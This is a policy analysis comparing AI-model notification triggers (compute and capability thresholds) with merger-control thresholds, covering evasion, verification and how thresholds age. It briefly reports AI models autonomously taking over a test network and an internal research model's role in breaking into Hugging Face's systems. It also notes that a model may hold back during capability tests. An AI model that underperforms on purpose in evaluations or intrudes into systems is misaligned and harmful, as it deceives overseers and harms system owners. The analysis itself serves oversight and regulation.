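The UK AI Security Institute tested two later OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network, which was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

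In this case a public body with no stake in the answer tested a developer's judgement about its own models. Outsiders can therefore check a danger level if they have the staff, a realistic test and access to the model with its safeguards off. The result is still open to argument, because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. That mistake may have made the task easier, whereas the faulty test of DeepSeek-R1 made a strong model look weak. Because both models succeeded every time, the institute's hardest network can no longer be used to tell which of two strong models is better at breaking in.

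Biology is harder to assess because nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone create a new weapon. The company has to infer this from safer tasks and expert opinion. Anthropic has a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

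His doubt is more serious for a notification trigger than for Anthropic's own decision. A company can still hold a model back if it finds out on the day the model is ready, but a regulator that finds out that day has had no time to prepare tests, find specialists or warn anyone.

### The comparison with share of supply

The closest equivalent to a capability trigger in merger control is the UK's share-of-supply test, which is based on the merging companies' combined share of a category of goods or services. Like a capability trigger, it measures something closer to the harm than size is. A capability trigger would have covered DeepSeek-V3 in much the same way as the UK test covered Roche's purchase of Spark.

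The drawback in both cases is uncertainty about what to measure. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chooses the category, and whoever chooses the benchmarks for a capability trigger has similar freedom. If the regulator had used only the competition problems, with GPT-4o's result as the threshold, 14 of the 33 models would have passed instead of nine, although at least one of the extra five has an implausible result. Mistral Large scores well above GPT-4o on mathematics but below it on science questions.

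British companies can tolerate this because notification is voluntary and the CMA applies the test itself in the cases it selects. Under the AI Act, notification is compulsory. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The British experience therefore supports a capability test applied by a regulator that chooses its cases, but gives much less support to a rule that makes developers apply the test to themselves and punishes them for mistakes.

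A capability test is also harder to use than a share test. A company's sales have already happened, so two careful people who agree on the category should calculate roughly the same share. A model's score depends on the tester's effort, the tools the model can use and the time it has to think. Shares of a category also add up to 100%, so at most four companies can hold a quarter of it, while any number of models can pass a capability test.

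Timing is the most important difference. The CMA could still order Facebook to sell Giphy after the purchase, but if a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can call back the copies. Recital 112 of the AI Act supports early notice of models that developers plan to release openly because safety measures may be harder to apply after release. An AI regulator therefore often cannot tolerate a late trigger as the CMA can.

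### Capability against the yardstick

The table applies the questions from the previous section's comparison of compute and company size to the three forms of capability trigger.

| | Danger level | Score on broad tests | Position relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer, sometimes a public institute | The developer, following the regulator's instructions | The developer, using rivals' results |
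| Can the developer tell early? | No, specialists must test the model | No, but tests take only days | No, and a rival's release can change the answer |
| Is it simple? | No | Fairly, once someone has chosen the tests | Fairly, if rivals' results are comparable |
| Can an outsider check it? | Yes, with specialists and full access | Yes, with access to the model | Only against models it can test |
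| Does it track harm? | Closely, for the dangers it names | Loosely | Loosely, and less well as models age |
| Typical miss | A danger nobody tested for | A weak general model with one dangerous skill | A dangerous model just over a year behind |
| Typical false alarm | A model whose help adds little in practice | An able model with no dangerous skill | A leading model at a time when none is dangerous |

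Outside checking is the most encouraging row in the table, but only a few people can do it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluation groups and public institutes employ a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. The UK institute alone has more than 100 technical staff. Private evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model, which gives them a reason to soften their conclusions. The EU has had stronger powers since August 2026, when the Commission became able to evaluate models itself. The first formal requests to developers went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. However, a regulator can use those powers only on models it already knows about.

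Early notice is the weakest point of capability triggers, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. How much this matters depends on where the harm would come from. If the worry is public misuse of a released model, a test result that arrives after training but before release is early enough, provided the developer waits. If the worry is theft of the model or harm from the company's own use of it, the danger begins inside the company, possibly before training has finished. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm even if its developer never offers it to customers.

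Supporters of capability triggers can reply that developers can forecast what a model will be able to do before it is finished. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers that want to leave the systemic risk category can already submit forecasts of benchmark results. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for GPAI models commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Developers also plan their spending on the assumption that larger models will be better, so they must have some expectation of what they will get.

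The evidence that these forecasts are good enough for a legal trigger is weak. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting capability from scaling laws as "still elusive", although their own method builds on related work. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, so a regulator relying on the trend would have expected that ability around November 2026, but it appeared in April. Forecasts are most likely to fail when a model improves suddenly, which is when early notice would be most useful.

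Tests during training are more promising. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds and can test them as they would a finished model. If a half-trained model can break into a protected network, the finished model probably can too, since further training usually adds abilities. A reassuring result is much less informative, because a copy saved before the later phases of training may be far less capable than the final model. A trigger based on tests during training would therefore raise few false alarms but could miss models that gain dangerous skills at the end.

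A rule that used forecasts would also have to state how sure a developer must be before it notifies. For compute, the guidelines require notice once a developer can foresee that it is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold, which works because the developer has already reserved the chips. For capability, two honest teams could estimate the chance that the same half-trained model will cross a danger level at 20% and 60%. The team with the higher estimate would have to notify, and the other would not.

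## How triggers are evaded

A company can avoid having to notify a regulator of a deal or model in three ways. It can stay under the threshold by agreeing a slightly lower price or planning a slightly smaller training run. It can get what it wants through a step that doesn't require notification. Or it can count in a way that makes the same deal or model look smaller. Most of the examples below were legal, and in many the company also had reasons unrelated to the regulator.

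### Staying under the number

Price triggers close some of the gaps that turnover thresholds leave, but companies can evade them by keeping a deal's price just below the threshold. The clearest evidence comes from the United States, where the main test is the size of the deal. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, studied American mergers and acquisitions from 2001 to 2019. They found 28% to 45% more deals just below the threshold than would be expected if the number of deals changed smoothly with price, a pattern economists call bunching. The threshold probably explains the extra deals, but nobody can tell which deals those are.

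They also looked for clusters where the law gave no reason for them. They found none at other prices, none in industries that are always exempt, such as hotels and real estate, and none below the following year's threshold, which was not yet in force. If the clustering came from a liking for round numbers, it would probably have shown up in at least one of these tests.

Sellers will not normally accept a lower price so that the buyer can avoid filing a notification, so buyers seem to compensate them in other ways. Deals just below the threshold more often included earn-outs, which are later payments that depend on how the business performs and leave room for judgement about the deal's value. Buyers in these deals also kept the target's chief executive more often.

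These deals were more likely to join rivals in the same industry. In the year after such a merger, the industry's average gross margin rose 1.1 percentage points more than after mergers just above the threshold. Competitors' share prices also did better when the deals were announced. That is suspicious because competitors should benefit from a merger that lets everyone raise prices, but not from one that only makes the buyer more efficient. The direct evidence on prices is limited to three consumer-goods deals, and prices rose only after the one just below the threshold. Kepler and colleagues estimate that catching all the suspect deals would add only 4% to 6% to the number of in-depth investigations.

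Drug companies that bought just below the notification threshold also discontinued more of the projects they acquired. *Killer Acquisitions*, by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, compares deals priced up to 10% below the threshold with deals priced up to 10% above it. Buyers discontinued 94.6% of the drug projects below the threshold and 83.3% of those above it. Fewer than 2% of the projects below it reached the market, compared with about 9% of those above. Projects that sold for such similar prices were probably about equally promising, so either buyers who meant to shelve a drug kept the price down, or the prospect of review discouraged them from shelving drugs they had to report.

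### Deals that nobody would have tried

Companies also respond to a threshold by attempting deals they would otherwise have avoided. In 2001 the United States raised its notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted a large group of deals. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) treats the change as an experiment. It uses difference-in-differences, which measures how the newly exempt deals changed and subtracts the change over the same years in deals the new rule did not affect. Takeovers slumped generally after 2000, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the slump with the effect of the law.

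Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Kepler and colleagues report Wollmann's estimate of up to 324 additional mergers a year between companies in the same industry, involving targets with combined annual revenue of $53 billion. Wollmann attributes practically all of the rise to companies reacting to the lack of review. This supports the Bundeskartellamt's claim, which nobody could check in Germany, that its price test deters harmful deals.

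Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that a rise in mergers between competitors does not show that customers paid more or got less. This is a fair criticism of the 2019 study, but Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis partly answers it. Microeconomic Insights' summary of that work, *How to Get Away with Merger*, reports that dialysis mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care, while the authorities policed reported mergers effectively.

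Wollmann found no bunching of dialysis deals just below the threshold and attributed this to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding a filing. Companies whose purchases are already small may also have no need to trim the price. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied publicly listed targets, where the parties can hardly manipulate the size of the deal. Mergers below the threshold still led to less research spending and fewer patents than mergers above it. Some of the harm below a threshold would therefore remain even if no company deliberately kept its deals under it.

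### Chips built to the limit

No study has yet found AI developers bunching below a compute threshold. The closest evidence concerns the chips they use. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

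Nvidia's A100 scored 312 x 16 = 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so the restriction narrowly covered it. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which did calculations as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on data exchange from its limits, so slowing the links no longer helped. It also added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, which made it harder to get round the rule with many smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 when the limit for a chip of its density was 2,400. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence.

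The 2022 export rule covered only chips that met all of its conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by failing one of them, and it chose the one that affected its customers least. The American AI laws that combine compute with company size have the same structure, although a company can't cut its revenue as easily as Nvidia cut the speed of the link between its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) adds that the export rules themselves don't stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips.

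Bunching in training compute would be hard to detect even if it were common. Merger researchers have deal prices, but the two usual estimates of a model's training compute can differ by a factor of two. An error that large would hide a cluster of models 10% below 10^26.

A threshold can also discourage useful work on models just below it. The industry position paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* warned in 2025 that a developer just below 10^25 FLOP might skip minor safety changes because the extra compute would push the model over the threshold. The risk is real but narrow, since such changes usually take little compute and would push a model over only if it was already very close.

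### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid a reported $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Microsoft bought no shares in Inflection, which stayed in business. Such deals are known as acquihires, or reverse acquihires. Three European authorities had to decide whether this one was a merger, and then whether they could review it.

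| Authority | Was it a merger? | Did it have power to review? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA (UK) | Yes, the team and its know-how were part of a business | Yes, under the share-of-supply test | Cleared in September 2024 |
| Bundeskartellamt | Yes | No, Inflection had too little activity in Germany | No review |
| European Commission | Yes | No, turnover was too low and the referral requests fell away | No review |

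Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to take the case. They withdrew their requests after the 2024 court ruling that limited such referrals.

All three authorities looked at what Microsoft had gained and ignored the form of the contract, so the deal's unusual structure did not take it outside European merger law. In Germany and at EU level, the deal fell outside the law because Inflection's user numbers and sales were too low to meet the ordinary tests, and a better definition of "merger" would not have changed that.

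American law is different because its notification rules cover purchases of shares and assets. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that the FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, and that hiring people does not require a filing either, whatever the price of the deal. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion, more than a hundred times the American threshold, for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Groq's founder and chief executive, its president and its core engineers joined Nvidia, and the companies made no filing. Google had made a similar deal in July 2025, paying about $2.4 billion to license the technology of the coding company Windsurf and hiring its chief executive.

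Groq is still independent and may license its technology to others, which is the best argument that Nvidia did not buy it. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal replied in a letter to Nvidia in March 2026 that the licence would be worth much less to anyone else now that the engineers had left. They are probably right, because the field moves so fast. But a company also ends up in this position when its engineers leave for better-paid jobs elsewhere, which nobody would call a merger.

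The American authorities share the senators' concern but have not settled on a rule. In January the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" (WilmerHale, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, 2026). In March the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for public comment on unreported deals that in effect eliminate a competitor (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification*, 2026). That month the FTC's senior antitrust official said that reverse acquihires seemed designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). In June Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency had got better at finding these deals early and was studying whether its existing tools were enough. The trade association NetChoice (2026) argues that the agencies can't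 widen the duty to notify through informal guidance and would need a full rulemaking. If it is right, the gap will probably stay open for some time.

### Models that never leave the company

A trigger based on release can miss a model that its developer uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, cited in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), a research model available only inside the company had the "broadest confirmed role" in the incident. A release trigger would not have alerted a regulator to this model.

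Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that stays in-house is disputed. Read alone, the Act's market condition and its exclusion for research models leave such a model out. Andrš argues that companies can't rely on this, and Recital 97 supports that view. It exempts a developer's own model only if the internal use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might well count as essential to them. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

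Recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research that found only narrow exceptions for AI systems used internally, but notes that nobody has worked out what the duties would mean in practice. A developer would have a respectable argument for keeping quiet about an internal model.

The simplest remedy is to attach the trigger to training. The American laws do this, so they cover a developer that never sells its model. But California's public report is due only on release, so for a model used internally, the state relies on the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that large developers must send it. A capability trigger can also cover internal models if the law requires testing before the company first uses the model.

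The comparison with acquihires is weaker on motive. Microsoft could have bought Inflection but chose another route, whereas AI developers keep models in-house for many reasons, including to test a dangerous model before anyone else can use it. A rule that applied only when the developer meant to avoid the regulator would miss most internal models, so the definition of the reportable event has to cover them regardless of motive.

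### Compute left out of the count

Training compute is a running total, and developers can make a model more capable with computation that the total leaves out. They mostly do this because it saves money, so the total can be too low even when nobody is trying to avoid the law.

| Source of ability | What the gap exploits | Rule that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's answers | The total leaves out the larger model's own training | Notify any model distilled from a model already above the threshold |
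| Combining finished models | The regulator may count only the largest part | Add the compute of every part, and count any shared base once |
| Further training of someone else's model | The second developer may start from zero | Carry the first developer's total forward |
| More computation each time the model runs | The total stops when training ends | Test the model with as much computation as its users can buy |

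Erben and colleagues would count the compute a larger model uses to produce detailed training signals for a smaller one. They would exclude the compute used to train the larger model, because nobody knows how to work out how much of its ability passes to the smaller one. The reasoning is sound, but the omission can be large. A developer could use 10^26 operations to train the first model and a small fraction of that on the second, and the second model's counted compute would look modest.

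Their rules for combined models are harder to defend. A developer that merges models sharing a base would add up the compute spent on each, so a base trained with 4 x 10^25 FLOP and two specialised versions that took another 10^25 each would total 6 x 10^25. But a developer that uses ten separately trained models of 10^25 as parts of a larger one would count only the largest part, so the total would be 10^25, not 10^26. They acknowledge that this could hide compute and suggest changing the rule if developers start to exploit it. It would be safer to add the parts from the start, because a developer that honestly ended up with a mediocre model could still rebut the presumption in Europe.

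Their 20% allowance for small items has a similar effect. A developer that used all of it could report a model trained with 1.2 x 10^26 operations as 0.96 x 10^26, which is below the American threshold.

Computation during use can replace a great deal of training. In Ansari's illustrative example, an ability takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason at length. A regulator cannot fix this by adding computation during use to the training total, because the amount depends on each customer and keeps growing after release.

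Capability tests have a similar problem, because a weak testing effort or a model that holds back can produce a score below the model's real ability. The best remedy is for outside testers with full access to repeat the tests.

### Looking at substance

Under Rule 801.90 of American merger law, the authorities disregard any transaction or device that parties use to avoid notification, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer describes the main cases.

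To build up a stake in a company without alerting it, some investors in the 1980s had an investment bank buy part of the shares and agreed to take them over later, so that on paper neither held enough shares to have to notify. The government treated the bank as the investors' agent. Several investors settled, including Donald Trump, who agreed to pay $750,000 in 1988. The construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in the chemical company Koppers, just under the $15 million threshold, while a partnership it had set up with two financial institutions bought more. Beazer paid $760,000.

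The largest case involved a deal that the companies were going to notify anyway. Toshiba needed to record the sale of its medical equipment business before its financial year ended in March 2016, which left no time for a review. Canon paid $6.1 billion at once for options and a special share, while a temporary holding company took the voting shares. Canon filed later and then exercised the options. The authorities argued that Canon had really acquired the business in March. The companies settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1% of the price.

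FTC staff then reduced the test to whether the benefit that motivates the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's reason was legitimate, but its structure failed the test because it got its money early only by delaying the filing. A structure chosen for a tax benefit would pass.

Parties may lawfully set a price just below the threshold, even if their only reason is to avoid a filing, because they really have paid less. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover most of the bunching that Kepler and colleagues found. HSF Kramer concludes that it normally doesn't cover acquihires either, since nobody holds shares for anyone else and nothing changes hands after a delayed filing. The exception would be a licence that is non-exclusive in name only, for example if the seller closes down after granting it. HSF Kramer advises on mergers and so has an interest in a narrow reading,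 but the decided cases are consistent with that reading, since all of them involved hidden ownership or payment before the filing.

An AI law could adopt the same rule and require developers to count any computation they moved out of a training run to stay below the threshold. This would cover a company that split one run between two subsidiaries. It would do little about distillation, because a developer can nearly always show that it used distillation to make the model cheaper to run.

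### Adding up the steps

Regulators can apply a rule that adds successive steps together without establishing motive. EU merger law treats two or more deals between the same parties within two years as a single deal, so a buyer gains nothing by acquiring a business in parts. The AI Act similarly adds up the compute one developer uses across a model's training stages. Otherwise, a developer that trained a model in four stages of 4 x 10^24 FLOP would never pass the 10^25 threshold.

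Triggers are harder to apply when a different company does the later training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) quotes the solution in California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered a new model made from a covered one if the further training took at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

That clause and the EU's one-third rule both look at each company separately. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 x 10^25 FLOP, and three other companies each add 9 x 10^24 in turn. Each addition is below a third of the original, but the final model has been trained with 5.7 x 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the original amount. A rule could add up the training compute across companies, but the industry position paper points out that later companies may not know the original figure, because developers disclose it only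 to the authorities. The regulator could keep the running totals itself, or tell a company that asks how much it may add. Either would be simpler than making every developer publish a number it regards as sensitive.

### Checking the declared figure

These rules help only if the declared compute is roughly accurate. Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Erben and colleagues propose several checks, each of which works against a different kind of false report.

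The first compares the operation counts estimated from the hardware and from the model's design. The hardware figure is a useful ceiling because it includes everything the chips did, however the developer labels it. But the two figures can differ by up to a factor of two even when both are honest, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of about a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. A developer that used 1.8 x 10^26 operations and declared 0.9 x 10^26 would not stand out. Erben and colleagues also suggest a third estimate from electricity use, which would help if the meter readings came from the power company.

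Benchmark results provide a check on declared compute that doesn't depend on the developer's records. Scaling laws predict roughly how well a model should perform for its compute, so a model that does much better than its declared figure implies deserves a closer look. A good score alone is weak evidence that the figure is false. DeepSeek-V3 did far better than its compute suggested, probably because its training was efficient. But a regulator would still want to know about such a model, because it will have found either a breach or a capable model that the compute threshold missed, which it can consider designating.

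Cloud providers hold better evidence because they already record which chips a customer used, and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates this as usable now. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of activity. It did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but the customers in those tests were not trying to disguise anything. A customer can also spread its work over several providers. About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so EU officials would often need a foreign government's help. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its provider to confirm the figure. Honest developers would gain from this, and the regulator would at least learn from a refusal where to look next.

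Employees may be the best source of information about an undeclared training run. A large run takes a big team and months of planning, so many people know roughly how much compute it used. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. These protections don't help if employees don't know what the company told the regulator. Publishing the list of notified models, without their compute figures, would let employees notice that one was missing.

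### How far evasion limits itself

Erben and colleagues count resistance to circumvention among the three main advantages of training compute as a basis for thresholds, because a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model. A buyer in a merger, by contrast, can get under a threshold by moving part of the price into an earn-out and still own the same company.

Scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much performance a developer loses by shrinking a training run to avoid notification. In a 2020 study, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly with the 0.05 power of training compute, so a tenfold increase lowers the error by about 11%. A developer that planned to use 5 x 10^26 operations and cut the run to 10^26 would raise its model's error by about 8%, losing most of the gain from a tenfold increase. A leading developer would be unlikely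 to accept that. But a developer that planned to use 1.1 x 10^26 operations could cut the run to 10^26 and raise the error by only about 0.5%, which customers would be unlikely to notice.

The argument is therefore strong for the largest models and weak for those near the threshold. This weakness matters less than it seems, because a developer willing to trim its run to avoid the threshold is usually not building the most advanced model of its time. The incentive also depends on what obligations the threshold triggers. Few developers would weaken a model to avoid a two-page form, but more might do so to avoid an annual audit.

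The claim that self-interest keeps developers above a compute threshold fails when they can replace the counted computation with something else. Distillation, longer reasoning at the time of use, and training methods that become more efficient every year all let a developer reduce training compute and keep much of the ability. Nvidia did something similar in hardware with the A800, which scored lower on the measure in the export rule but calculated as fast as the chip it replaced. Erben and colleagues limit their claim to the "current training paradigm", and it has already weakened as compute has shifted towards the later phases of training and towards use. A regulator that relies on the claim needs to check, for each new method, whether developers who use it to save compute still lose ability.

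## Setting the number and keeping it current

A threshold can stop working even if no one evades it. The number in the law stays the same while prices rise, companies grow and developers train larger models, so it eventually covers different events from those lawmakers intended. Merger thresholds take decades to become noticeably outdated, but a compute threshold can become outdated within a year.

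### How lawmakers choose a number

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues write that a regulator has to balance which models it wants to catch, how many it can examine, and what the rule costs the developers it covers. Merger authorities weigh much the same things.

Lawmakers tend to start from a known case, which caps the threshold but leaves a wide choice below it. Facebook paid $19 billion for WhatsApp, so a German price threshold of €4 billion would have caught the deal as surely as the €400 million that Germany chose. For the EU's AI Act, the obvious case was OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose 10^25 to catch the most advanced models of the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, which no known model had reached. According to Epoch AI's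 *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first to pass it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

Limited staff and the cost to developers are reasons to set the threshold higher. Even a small increase can cut the workload a lot, because many models are only just above the threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 models from 2023 to mid-2025 that developers probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it gives a compute figure for 25 of them. The table shows how many of those 25 meet or exceed various thresholds.

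| Threshold (FLOP) | Models caught | Examples of models below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 2 x 10^25 | 16 | Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large |
| 5 x 10^25 | 6 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 | 2 | GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |

These counts are rough. Epoch AI had precise information for only nine of the 33 models. It inferred many of the other figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. It also found 22 more models that might be above 10^25.

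### How merger thresholds age

When Congress raised the American threshold to $50 million in 2001, it also required the FTC to adjust the figure every year from 2005 in line with gross national product, the total income of the country's residents. The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million. The adjustment can also lower the threshold, which fell from $94 million to $92 million in 2021 after the economy shrank during the pandemic.

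The FTC has no discretion over the indexed threshold, so companies have nothing to lobby about, and the threshold stays about the same size relative to the economy. But indexation preserves any mistake in the original figure. The rise in mergers between competitors that Wollmann found after the 2001 change suggests that $50 million may have been too high, in which case indexation has kept the threshold too high for two decades.

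The EU does not index its merger thresholds to inflation. The €5 billion and €250 million in its main turnover test date from the first merger regulation in 1989. Prices in Europe have roughly doubled since then, so the thresholds have fallen by about half in real terms without anyone deciding to lower them. The Commission received about 60 notifications a year in the early 1990s and now receives 300 to 400. Inflation probably explains only a small part of the increase, since the EU has also grown from 12 members to 27 and added an alternative test in 1998. The drift may even have helped, because critics of the thresholds mostly complain that they miss deals, and inflation makes them catch slightly more.

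Germany changes its figures by legislation, in large and irregular steps. In 2021, along with the increase to €17.5 million for the smaller company, it raised the other company's domestic turnover threshold from €25 million to €50 million. The Bundeskartellamt received about 1,200 notifications in 2020 and about 800 in 2022. Some of that fall probably came from a weaker market for mergers, but most came from the new figures. For years before the change, companies had to notify small deals that the law then exempted.

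All of these thresholds change slowly compared with AI. The American figure has risen by a factor of about 2.7 since 2001. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2.7 in a little over seven months.

### Larger models and cheaper abilities

A compute threshold ages in two opposite directions, and a worked example shows how. Suppose a government set its threshold in late 2023 at 10^25 FLOP, and that this was exactly the size of the largest training run at the time. (In reality the largest run was several times bigger.)

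If the largest run grows five-fold a year, it reaches 5 x 10^25 FLOP after one year, 2.5 x 10^26 after two and 1.25 x 10^27 after three. By then it is 125 times the threshold, which started at the frontier. Epoch AI's overview of its work gives a range of four- to six-fold growth a year, which would put the largest run at 64 to 216 times the threshold after three years.

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the trend has held for all three years. The same overview lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released about a year and a half earlier, in December 2023. That growth fits the trend, but estimates for newer models are scarce.

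Growth in training compute may also slow. Part of it came from longer training runs, which have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing replaced it, five-fold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the largest runs cannot keep growing five-fold a year without eventually using most of the world's new chips. Even at 3.6-fold growth, after three years the frontier would be about 46 times above a threshold originally set at its level.

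Meanwhile, each level of capability takes less compute to reach over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a curve that plots a model's capability against its training compute. A better training method or cleaner data moves the whole curve, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute.

Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of roughly three- to four-fold a year, one of them from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the rate at about 3.5-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to be able to halt the development of advanced AI, gives much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic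 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, MIRI tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach it. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that used subjective weights was about 60-fold.

The table shows how much compute a developer would need after three years to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after three years |
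|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 x 10^23 |
| 3.5-fold | 2.3 x 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 x 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 x 10^19 |

The last figure is less than two days of computation on one Nvidia A100, so it is very hard to believe that a 60-fold rate could last three years for any one ability. Distillation may be part of the explanation, because it makes small models look very efficient by MIRI's method. But a low-compute model with a dangerous ability is a problem for a regulator however its developer built it, so the higher estimates still matter.

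With the middle estimates, a regulator that wants to hear about the most advanced models should have raised the threshold from 10^25 to about 1.25 x 10^27 over the three years. A regulator that wants to hear about every model as capable as the best ones of 2023 should have lowered it to about 2.3 x 10^23, which is more than 5,000 times smaller. A threshold left at 10^25 catches far too many models for the first regulator and too few for the second, which is interested in a fixed level of danger.

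In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues for the second aim. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, considers a system in which governments ban training above a compute threshold, and concludes that they would have to lower the threshold once developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. If one consumer chip were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. The reasoning also applies to a notification threshold, except that a miss means an unreported model rather than an illegal one.

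A regulator would struggle to keep lowering the threshold. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and most of them were far from dangerous. Erben and colleagues would therefore lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other regulatory tools for abilities that have become cheap to develop. They also point out that an ability becomes less dangerous as people adapt to it and use AI for defence. This weakens the case for lowering the threshold, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody has measured how fast society adapts.

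### Counting the models above the line

Several groups have forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute available for AI, with median growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed developers would use 40% of it to train released models until 2027 and 30% from then on, and divided this amount among large and small models in the proportions they found between 2017 and 2023. Epoch AI based its forecast on the investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

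| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

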